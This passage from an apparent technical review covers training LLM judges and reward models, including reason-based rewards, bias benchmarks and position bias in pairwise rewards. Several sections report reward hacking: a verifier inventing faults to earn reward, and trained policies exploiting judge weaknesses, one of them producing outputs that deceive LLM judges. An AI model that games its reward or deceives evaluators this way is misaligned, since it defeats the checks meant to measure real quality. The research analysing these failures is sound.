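| None | 25.1% | 23.9% |
| Reward for the verdict | 21.1% | 16.8% |
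| Reward for the verdict and the reasons | 37.2% | 25.3% |

Training on verdicts alone made the judge's reasons worse, although it taught the judge to pick the preferred response in the training data as well as the combined reward did. The share of reasons that praised one response without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%. With the combined reward, it fell almost to zero. Wang and colleagues suggest that careful checking takes effort and adds little to the chance of a correct verdict, so training gradually replaces it with cues that take less effort.

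The combined reward improved verdicts on other tests too. On *JudgeBench*, a 14-billion-parameter judge was 79.1% accurate with the combined reward and 70.0% without it. For a 30-billion-parameter judge, the figures were 82.0% and 75.7%. Both differences are more than twice their standard error. But the combined reward uses experts' explanations, which the other judge never learned from, so the gain may come partly from having more information about each pair. The improvement in the reasons carried over poorly to creative writing, which a different group had annotated. There, the judge recovered only 1.4 points more than before training.

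A second study found a similar decline, though not in every case. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, counted how many correct verdicts came with reasons that missed the decisive difference between the responses:

| Training | 8B, HelpSteer3 | 14B, HelpSteer3 | 8B, PPE Preference | 14B, PPE Preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 40.0% | 45.2% | 36.9% |
| Reward for the verdict | 44.6% | 46.9% | 47.4% | 45.7% |
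| Reward only if the verdict and reasons are right | 34.6% | 29.2% | 34.9% | 26.9% |

Training with the verdict reward clearly worsened the larger judge's reasons but hardly changed the smaller judge's. The stricter reward, which requires good reasons, improved the reasons of both. Accuracy changed little in comparison. On HelpSteer3, the larger judge scored 74.1% before training, 75.5% with the verdict reward and 76.3% with the stricter reward.

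Lai and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro write the reference reasons, or compile them from several experts' reviews. Gemini 3 Pro also checked whether a judge's reasons matched them. When Gemini 3 Pro was itself the judge, only 5.6% of its correct verdicts on HelpSteer3 had reasons that failed this check, a far lower share than for most other models. The measure therefore probably favours reasoning that resembles Gemini's. This does not explain why the larger judge's reasons got worse with training on verdicts, since all versions were checked against the same references.

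### Rewarding a proof checker for real faults

A proof either has a given fault or does not, whereas people may prefer a chat reply for several good reasons. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, relied on this difference to train a verifier, a pointwise judge that lists the faults in a proof and then scores it. A complete and rigorous proof gets 1, a sound proof with minor errors or omitted details gets 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed proof gets 0. Answer B to the AIME problem would probably get only 0.5 because it does not prove its list of bases.

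Mathematicians scored a sample of machine-written proofs, and the first version of the verifier earned

1 − |its score − the mathematicians' score|

if its output had the right format, and nothing otherwise. Shao and colleagues noticed a gap in this reward. When a proof really is flawed, the verifier can earn full marks by giving the right low score and inventing the fault.

To close the gap, they trained a meta-verifier, which reads the proof and the verifier's analysis and checks whether the faults described exist and justify the score. Mathematicians supplied the training labels by grading the verifier's analyses. The verifier's reward is now the product of three terms: format, closeness to the correct score, and the meta-verifier's rating. If a proof deserves 0.5 and the verifier gives it 0.5, the verifier used to earn 1 even when the fault it described was imaginary. Now it earns 1 if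 the fault is real and 0 if it is imaginary.

The average rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, but the accuracy of its scores did not change. This differs from the preference judges of Wang and colleagues, whose verdicts improved with better reasons. The better analyses were still more useful, because a person or model revising the proof needs to know where the fault is.

The rise in the rating is weaker evidence than it looks, because the meta-verifier that measured it also supplied the reward. Training could have taught the verifier to write analyses that this meta-verifier accepts even if they are wrong. Ratings from mathematicians before and after the change would be stronger evidence.

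The meta-verifier also checks only the faults that the verifier names, so a verifier that finds one fatal error and overlooks another can still earn full marks. Shao and colleagues reduce this risk by running the verifier many times on the same proof, which makes it more likely to find a real fault. They use these repeated runs to label new proofs automatically. A proof gets a low score if enough runs report faults that the meta-verifier confirms, and full marks if no run finds a valid fault. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely. In spot checks, the labels agreed well with experts' judgments, but a proof whose faults every run misses would enter the training data labelled as correct.

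### Biases that swapping cannot reveal

Rewarding good reasons requires reference explanations or a trained checker. It takes less work to look for particular wrong reasons, such as length, and train against those. *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents JudgeBiasBench, a test for 12 biases. For most of them, a language model rewrites a pair of responses so that a feature such as length, confident wording or attractive formatting appears only in the worse one. A second model then confirms that the better response is still better. Other changes add a claim that 90% of people prefer the worse response, or put a statement such as "I am a woman" in front of the better one.

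Sensitivity is the share of originally correct verdicts that become wrong after the change:

| Judge | Length | Formatting | Majority claim | Position | All 12 biases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.2% | 22.1% | 19.5% | 9.6% | 10.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.5% | 17.6% | 15.1% | 7.9% | 11.8% |
| o4-mini | 30.5% | 13.7% | 8.8% | 9.1% | 12.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 41.2% | 22.4% | 21.7% | 45.8% | 22.2% |
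| Auto-J-13B | 73.8% | 61.9% | 31.6% | 15.5% | 38.5% |

A judge can do well on position and badly on other biases. Auto-J, an older judge trained by SFT, has a position score of only 15.5%, but three quarters of its correct verdicts became wrong when the worse response was longer. The position column also understates the problem, because the test always moves the better response from first place to second. The column therefore includes only flips towards the first slot, and a judge that strongly favours the second would look almost unbiased.

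The overall figures also include ordinary variation. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the changes turned 384 correct verdicts into wrong ones and 291 wrong verdicts into correct ones, a net loss of about two points in accuracy. For Auto-J, the numbers were 1,149 and 201, a net loss of 21 points. The results for gender and race are limited because the test has no neutral statement for comparison, and an irrelevant personal statement may make a response slightly worse whatever group it mentions.

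Zhou and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-7B against these biases. They used GPT-4o to write additional wrong responses with the misleading features. After a short round of SFT, they trained the model on the enlarged set with GRPO, rewarding correct verdicts and penalizing bad formatting. The table compares this model with one trained the same way without the additional responses. The last four tests require a correct verdict in both orders.

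| Measure | Before training | Trained without altered pairs | Trained with altered pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity to the 12 biases | 26.9% | 20.7% | 10.8% |
| Accuracy on original pairs | 71.8% | 73.1% | 72.1% |
| Accuracy on altered pairs | 61.4% | 64.9% | 77.4% |
| RewardBench | 68.3% | 80.4% | 79.7% |
| JudgeBench | 37.1% | 53.4% | 49.7% |
| RMB | 59.3% | 61.6% | 60.7% |
| RM-Bench | 45.8% | 61.8% | 59.3% |

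Training on the altered pairs halved the judge's sensitivity. Zhou and colleagues report that its general ability was largely preserved, and it did score much higher than the untrained model. But compared with the same training without altered pairs, it scored 0.7 to 3.7 points lower on all four general tests. The largest drop, on *JudgeBench*, is within the sampling error, but because all four scores fell, training on altered pairs probably reduces general ability slightly.

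The accuracy on altered pairs suggests a possible source of this drawback. A judge that ignored the misleading features should do about equally well on the original and altered pairs. After training, the judge did 5.3 points better on the altered pairs, and two reward models trained on similar data did 5.0 and 6.5 points better. Most of the added features appeared only in worse responses, both in training and in the test. The models may therefore have learned to penalize long, confident or well-formatted answers, which would raise their accuracy on this test but lower it wherever such an answer is the better one. The remedy would be to add each feature to the better response in half the training pairs so that it no longer predicts the label, much like balancing the letters A and B.

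## Using the judge to train another model

A judge can also supply the reward for training another model, the policy, on tasks that have no verifiable reward, such as writing essays and giving advice. Choosing a judge for this purpose is harder than choosing one for evaluation, because the policy learns to write more of whatever the judge rewards.

### From verdicts to rewards

The trainer can use GRPO here too, and a pointwise judge fits easily because it scores each answer. However, whole-number scores often tie, and GRPO learns nothing from answers with equal rewards. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) therefore averages the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gives each one. If the judge gives a probability of 0.6 to a score of 7 and 0.4 to a score of 8, the reward is 7.4.

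A pairwise judge only picks a winner, so the trainer has to build the reward from comparisons. There are several ways to do this:

- Compare every answer in the group with every other, and reward each with the share of comparisons it wins. Eight answers need 28 comparisons, or 56 in both orders. Liu and colleagues found that this took about six times as long as training with a pointwise judge.
- Compare each answer with one reference. *Each Prompt Matters* (2025) gives 1 if the judge finds the policy's answer at least as good as a reference answer, and 0 otherwise. *Writing-Zero* instead uses a random answer from the same group as the reference.
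- Count wins against several "anchor" answers from a fixed model, or run repeated knockout rounds within the group, as in *Tournament-GRPO* (2026).
- Sample only two answers, let the judge pick one, and update the policy with DPO. This is called online DPO, because the pairs come from the current policy and not from a fixed collection.

How the reward is computed from a judge's verdicts can matter as much as the judge. In *RRC*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B with one pairwise judge and several ways of computing the reward. When the reward was the probability of the judge's final letter, the trained model scored 35.8% on the chat test AlpacaEval 2 and 41.2% on the competition problems in MATH-500. Counting wins within the group raised these scores to 38.7% and 46.4%, and counting wins against anchors raised them to 39.4% and 47.8%. A scalar reward model trained on the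 same preferences gave 33.2% and 42.0%, so the pairwise judge had little advantage over it until the trainer counted wins. Wang and colleagues attribute the weaker results of the probability reward to the judge's written reasoning, which often leaves the final letter with a probability close to 0 or 1, even when one answer is only slightly better.

### When the policy adapts to the judge

A fixed test measures a judge's average accuracy on answers collected beforehand, but a policy in training keeps producing new answers, and training favours those that the judge wrongly rewards. Suppose one answer in 1,000 has a feature that makes the judge wrongly approve of it. On a fixed test, this lowers accuracy by at most 0.1 points. But if that answer is the only one rewarded in a group of eight, GRPO gives it an advantage of +2.646, the highest possible for that group size. Each such update makes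 the feature more common until it appears in most answers, which is called reward hacking.

The problem is easy to measure in mathematics, because an answer key shows whether the policy really improved. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter policy's accuracy stayed flat with rewards from a judge, which accepted some fluent solutions with wrong results. With rewards from the answer key, accuracy rose by 5.4 points (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 9.6). A smaller policy did not clearly improve with either reward, so its lack of progress is not evidence about the judge.

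A policy can train on a judge's rewards without hacking them. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) compared the reward with the answer key for all 25,600 answers that a policy wrote during each training run. The judge gives calibrated probabilities, so answers it rates at 70% are right about 70% of the time. The average reward it gave never exceeded the policy's true accuracy. The policy benefited only to a limited extent, though, because in 57% of the groups of eight answers, all were right or all were wrong.

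How widely the rewards differ also matters. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that training is slow when a reward model gives the policy's answers nearly equal rewards, even if it ranks them correctly. A more accurate reward model can therefore train a policy more slowly than a less accurate one, and the best reward model for one policy may not be the best for another. GRPO partly avoids this problem because it divides by the rewards' standard deviation, which enlarges small differences, but it cannot separate answers with equal rewards.

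Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, tested the effect of ties on medical and scientific questions. The judge checked each answer against a list of criteria, giving each criterion either a true-or-false verdict or a rating from 0 to 10. Ratings produced fewer ties in all eight settings, and training on them produced the better policy in 10 of 16 comparisons. With the stronger of two judges, ratings led to the better policy in seven of eight comparisons, although this judge's ratings were less accurate than its true-or-false verdicts. With the weaker judge, they did so in only three of eight. Many of the differences are no larger than the variation between repeated runs.

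In *Writing-Zero*, the less accurate of two judges trained the better writer. A scalar reward model picked the preferred text in 64.7% of pairs in a creative writing test, and a pairwise judge did so in 57.5%. But the policy trained with the scalar model ended up writing largely unreadable text and scored 2.83 on the researchers' own test, compared with 3.84 for the policy trained with the pairwise judge. On a public benchmark, the policy that wrote unreadable text scored higher. The two policies were also trained with different update rules, so the judge may not explain the whole difference. When the researchers started from a model already trained to write, people preferred the policy trained with the pairwise judge in 28 cases and the other in 18, with 120 ties, a difference that could easily be chance.

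Two judges with the same accuracy can also have different effects because their mistakes fall on different pairs. Raychev and colleagues show this for DPO. Let Δ be how much more the policy favours the better answer over the worse one than its frozen starting copy does, measured in log-probability. The loss is −log σ(βΔ) if the judge labels the pair correctly and −log σ(−βΔ) if it does not. The two gradients differ by

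β∇Δ

so the damage from a wrong label depends on how changing the policy's parameters would change Δ for that particular pair. An accuracy score counts every mistake equally.

### Policies trained for a reference judge that reasons

Liu and colleagues, from Meta and Yale, tested whether using judges that reason to train other models gives better results. Their reference judge was gpt-oss-120b, which reasons before it answers. It scored answers to a wide range of prompts on a scale from 0 to 9, and the researchers trained smaller Qwen3 judges to give the same scores. These smaller judges then supplied the rewards for training three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, and the reference judge scored those models' answers to 1,000 new prompts.

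Some judges learned by SFT to give a score directly. Others learned to reason before scoring, first by SFT on the reference judge's reasoning (distillation) and then by GRPO. The table shows how closely several judges agreed with the reference judge before policy training, on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

| Judge | Agreement with the reference | Policies' scores from the reference |
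|---|---|---|
| 14B, direct | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
| 14B, direct, with criteria written by the reference | 89.7 | Rose, then fell |
| 4B, reasoning, GRPO only | 85.1 | Stayed low or fell |
| 8B, reasoning, GRPO only | 86.0 | Stayed low or fell |
| 4B, reasoning, distillation and GRPO | 85.9 | Rose to high levels |
| 8B, reasoning, distillation and GRPO | 89.3 | Rose to high levels |

Almost every policy eventually earned close to the maximum score from the judge that trained it. Policies trained with direct judges then scored lower with the reference judge, which is the usual sign of reward hacking. Larger direct judges delayed this fall, but neither they nor a KL penalty prevented it. A judge's agreement with the reference on the fixed test did not predict these results. The 14-billion-parameter direct judge agreed with the reference more closely than the distilled 4-billion-parameter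 judge did, yet only the distilled judge trained policies whose reference scores kept improving.

Distillation was essential. It raised the 4-billion-parameter judge's agreement by less than one point but completely changed the outcome for the policies trained with that judge. GRPO contributed much less and mainly fixed the output format. After distillation, 5% to 10% of the judge's outputs were malformed, for example because they repeated endlessly, and GRPO cut this to under 1%.

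Longer reasoning also helped. Judges trained on short reasoning, averaging 43 tokens, were easier to exploit than those averaging 200 tokens, and judges averaging 982 tokens gave the best results. However, serving the reasoning judge took as many GPUs as training the policy.

However, Liu and colleagues found that the most successful policy, based on Llama 3.1 8B, earned its high scores by producing outputs that deceive LLM judges, including GPT-4.1 on a public benchmark. A high score from the reference judge therefore did not prove that the policy's answers were good.

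This also suggests that distillation may help because the smaller judge acquires the reference's weaknesses along with its reasoning. If the smaller judge overrates an output, the reference is then more likely to overrate it too. A judge trained without that reasoning has different weaknesses, and the reference can detect outputs that exploit them. Liu and colleagues' experiments do not separate this explanation from a real improvement in judging.

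### Policies trained for a reference judge that answers directly

Raychev and colleagues reached the opposite result in creative writing. They trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to predict, without reasoning first, which of two Reddit stories had more votes. This reference judge agreed with the votes on 79% of new pairs. They then used it to label stories for training smaller Qwen3 judges. They trained some of these with SFT to give only a letter, and others with GRPO to reason before answering. The GRPO training included an agreement bonus, which had practically no effect.

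The reasoning judges were more accurate than the direct judges on the fixed test at every size. The researchers then used both kinds to train policies by online DPO and had the reference judge compare stories the policies wrote at different stages of training. They converted the results to Elo ratings, as used in chess, where a 100-point lead corresponds to winning about 64% of comparisons. The table shows how much higher the best rating was with the direct judge than with the reasoning judge.

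| Policy size | Judge size | Direct judge's lead, Elo | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7B | 4B | +113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4B | 0.6B | +41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4B | 1.7B | +145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4B | 4B | +135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4B | 8B | +41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4B | 14B | +269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8B | 4B | +302 | 158 to 573 |

Training with the direct judge produced the better policy in seven of eight settings, and in five of those the interval for the lead excludes zero. The average lead of 126 points corresponds to winning about 67% of comparisons. The intervals cover only uncertainty in the comparisons, not variation between training runs, which could be large.

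Policies trained by reasoning judges also fell further from their best rating to their last, by an average of 130 points, compared with 60 for those trained by direct judges. In one experiment with a 4-billion-parameter policy and a reasoning judge of the same size, the policy's rating from the reference fell from 803 to 502 between steps 320 and 460, while the rating from its own judge kept rising.

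More training can make a judge more accurate but worse for training another model. Raychev and colleagues saved a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge at several points during its GRPO training. Its accuracy on the fixed test rose from 79.2% after 250 steps to 82.3% after 300, but the 250-step version trained the better policy. This is a single comparison, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

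Here too, the reference judge's approval is doubtful evidence of good writing. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the best policy trained by a direct judge began with the same line. The researchers also used a different model, the 235-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, to compare stories from the best policies in two settings. It chose the stories from policies trained by direct judges in 42 of 80 comparisons (52.5%, confidence interval 42% to 63%). These policies won 17 of 40 comparisons when the judges had 4 billion parameters and 25 of 40 when they had 14 billion. These results neither confirm nor rule out an advantage for direct judges.

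### Why the results differ

The two studies differ in almost every part of the design:

| | Liu and colleagues | Raychev and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Reference judge | gpt-oss-120b, reasons first | Qwen3-32B trained on Reddit votes, answers directly |
| Task | General instructions | Short stories |
| Judging format | Mostly scores from 0 to 9 | Comparison of two stories |
| Training of reasoning judges | Distillation from the reference, then GRPO | GRPO only |
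| Policy training | GRPO, up to 1,200 steps | Online DPO, about 460 steps |
| Better teacher by the reference's standard | Reasoning judge | Direct judge in seven of eight settings |

The studies agree on reasoning judges trained without distillation. When Liu and colleagues skipped it, their reasoning judges were exploited much like direct ones. Raychev and colleagues trained all their reasoning judges without distillation from the reference judge, because it writes no reasoning to copy. GRPO with a reward for the verdict may also leave a judge's reasons poor, as other studies found, and poor reasons may fail on unfamiliar answers.

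The choice of reference judge could explain much of the remaining conflict. In both studies, the judges that most resembled the reference trained better models. Liu and colleagues used a reference that reasons, and the judges that had copied its reasoning did best. In Raychev and colleagues' study, the reference and the most successful judges all answer directly after SFT. They suggest that their direct judges may share preferences with the reference that have little to do with quality, but they did not test this.

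The judging format is a weaker explanation, because when Liu and colleagues repeated their experiment with pairwise judges and one policy, the reasoning judge again did better by the reference's standard. The subject could matter more. A judge can use reasoning to check whether an answer follows the instructions, but the quality of a story depends more on taste.

The effect of the policy algorithm is harder to assess. GRPO with scores uses how much the answers' scores differ, while online DPO uses only which answer won. Training length may also matter, because Liu and colleagues' policies improved slowly until somewhere between steps 700 and 1,000 and then rapidly. Raychev and colleagues stopped their main runs well before that, although the two studies use different amounts of data per step.

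Scoring the same policies with both reference judges would show how much the result depends on which one is used. Both can give bad output high scores, so the experiment would also need human readers.

### How position bias becomes a reward

Suppose a policy writes four equally good answers, and a pairwise judge always picks whichever answer is shown first. The judge compares each pair once, with the earlier-sampled answer first. Each answer's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins.

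| Answer | Shown first | Reward, one order | Advantage | Reward, both orders | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 of 3 times | 1 | +1.34 | 0.5 | none |
| 2 | 2 of 3 times | 0.67 | +0.45 | 0.5 | none |
| 3 | 1 of 3 times | 0.33 | −0.45 | 0.5 | none |
| 4 | never | 0 | −1.34 | 0.5 | none |

When the judge evaluates the answers in only one order, the policy learns to write more answers like the first and fewer like the fourth, although they are equally good. If the fourth were the only correct answer, it would still have the lowest advantage. Judging both orders removes this false signal, but this judge then provides no signal.

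A weaker bias can distort the advantages just as much. If the judge picks the first answer 62.5% of the time, the expected rewards are 0.625, 0.542, 0.458 and 0.375. Their distances from the mean and their standard deviation are both a quarter of those under the stronger bias. The advantages therefore approach those in the table if the trainer averages many votes on each comparison, with the answers in the same order each time. With a single vote per comparison, random variation hides part of the pattern.

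*One Worse Image Flips the Winner* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports this effect in the training of an image generator. The generator produced eight images per prompt, and a model that reads images compared each pair once, with the earlier image first. The first image won 62.5% of about 717,000 comparisons. The average reward fell steadily from 0.625 for the first of the eight images to 0.376 for the last, almost exactly what the bias alone would produce if all eight were equally good.

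They then compared three ways of using the same judge, each with 16 training runs. They measured the share of prompts on which a separate model of human preferences rated the trained generator's image above the original generator's.

| Reward | Comparisons per group | Share of prompts won |
|---|---|---|
| One order | 28 | 62.6% |
| Both orders, counting votes | 56 | 63.2% |
| Both orders, adding the log-odds | 56 | 66.4% |

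Judging in one order scored 3.84 points below the best method, with a confidence interval of 0.22 to 7.46. Adding the second order and counting votes gained only about 0.6 points. Most of the improvement came with the switch to log-odds, which usually give a winner even when the two orders produce different votes. In a set of closely matched images, the judge's vote changed with the order on 45% of the pairs.

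The modest loss from judging in one order is plausible, because an image's position in the group is unrelated to its content. The false advantages favour different kinds of image in different groups, so over many updates they act mostly as noise. Chang and colleagues say their results are consistent with this explanation but do not claim to have proved it. When they used the judge to pick one image out of eight, with no later groups to average out the error, the loss was much larger. Judging in one order achieved 47.7% of the possible improvement over a random choice, against 56.1% for votes in both orders and 64.2% for log-odds.

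If the trainer instead compares each answer with a reference and always shows the policy's answer first, every answer in the group benefits equally from the bias. GRPO removes this shared benefit when it subtracts the group's mean reward. But if the bias is strong enough for every answer to win, all the rewards are equal and the policy learns nothing from that prompt.

### Evidence from text

The calculation for four answers also applies to text, and text judges used for training have position bias. *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF* (2025) reports that a pairwise reward model built from a pretrained language model often favours one position, and adds a penalty for inconsistent judgements when the order changes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which wrote example judgements for *Writing-Zero*, gave the first text the higher score about 60% of the time.

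Developers guard against order effects in different ways. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* randomises the order of answers when it collects rewards. *Think Before You Score* (2026), a study of image generation, avoids pairwise rewards because a verdict that reverses with the order would give contradictory feedback on the same pair. Pointwise judging does not fully prevent order effects when one prompt contains several criteria. Zhang and colleagues found that a small judge marked more criteria as met when it checked the whole list at once than when it checked each one separately, and the increase was largest in the early and middle parts of the list.

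None of these text studies trains the same policy twice with the same judge, once showing the judge each pair of answers in a single order and once in both orders, so it is unknown how much single-order judging harms text policies.

Raychev and colleagues judge each pair of stories in both orders and drop it if the verdicts cancel. With the four outcomes defined earlier, a share R of the pairs gets a correct label, a share W gets a wrong one, and the flips drop out. The surplus of correct over wrong labels is

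R − W = 2 × per-order accuracy − 1

Judging each pair once, in random order, gives the same expected surplus of correct over wrong labels as judging it in both orders and dropping the pairs whose verdict flips. The flipped pairs would add equal numbers of correct and wrong labels on average, so dropping them reduces noise but leaves the average signal unchanged, if every pair counts equally in the update.

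The same formula can be used to estimate how much a policy could gain from a judge trained against position bias. Before EIS-GRPO training, Xu and colleagues' judge would have labelled about 491 of 1,000 pairs like those in *JudgeBench* correctly and 197 wrongly, a surplus of 294 correct labels. After training, it would label about 569 correctly and 243 wrongly, a surplus of 326. The policy would receive 18% more labelled pairs, but the surplus would grow by only 11% because it depends on per-order accuracy, which rose by 1.6 points.
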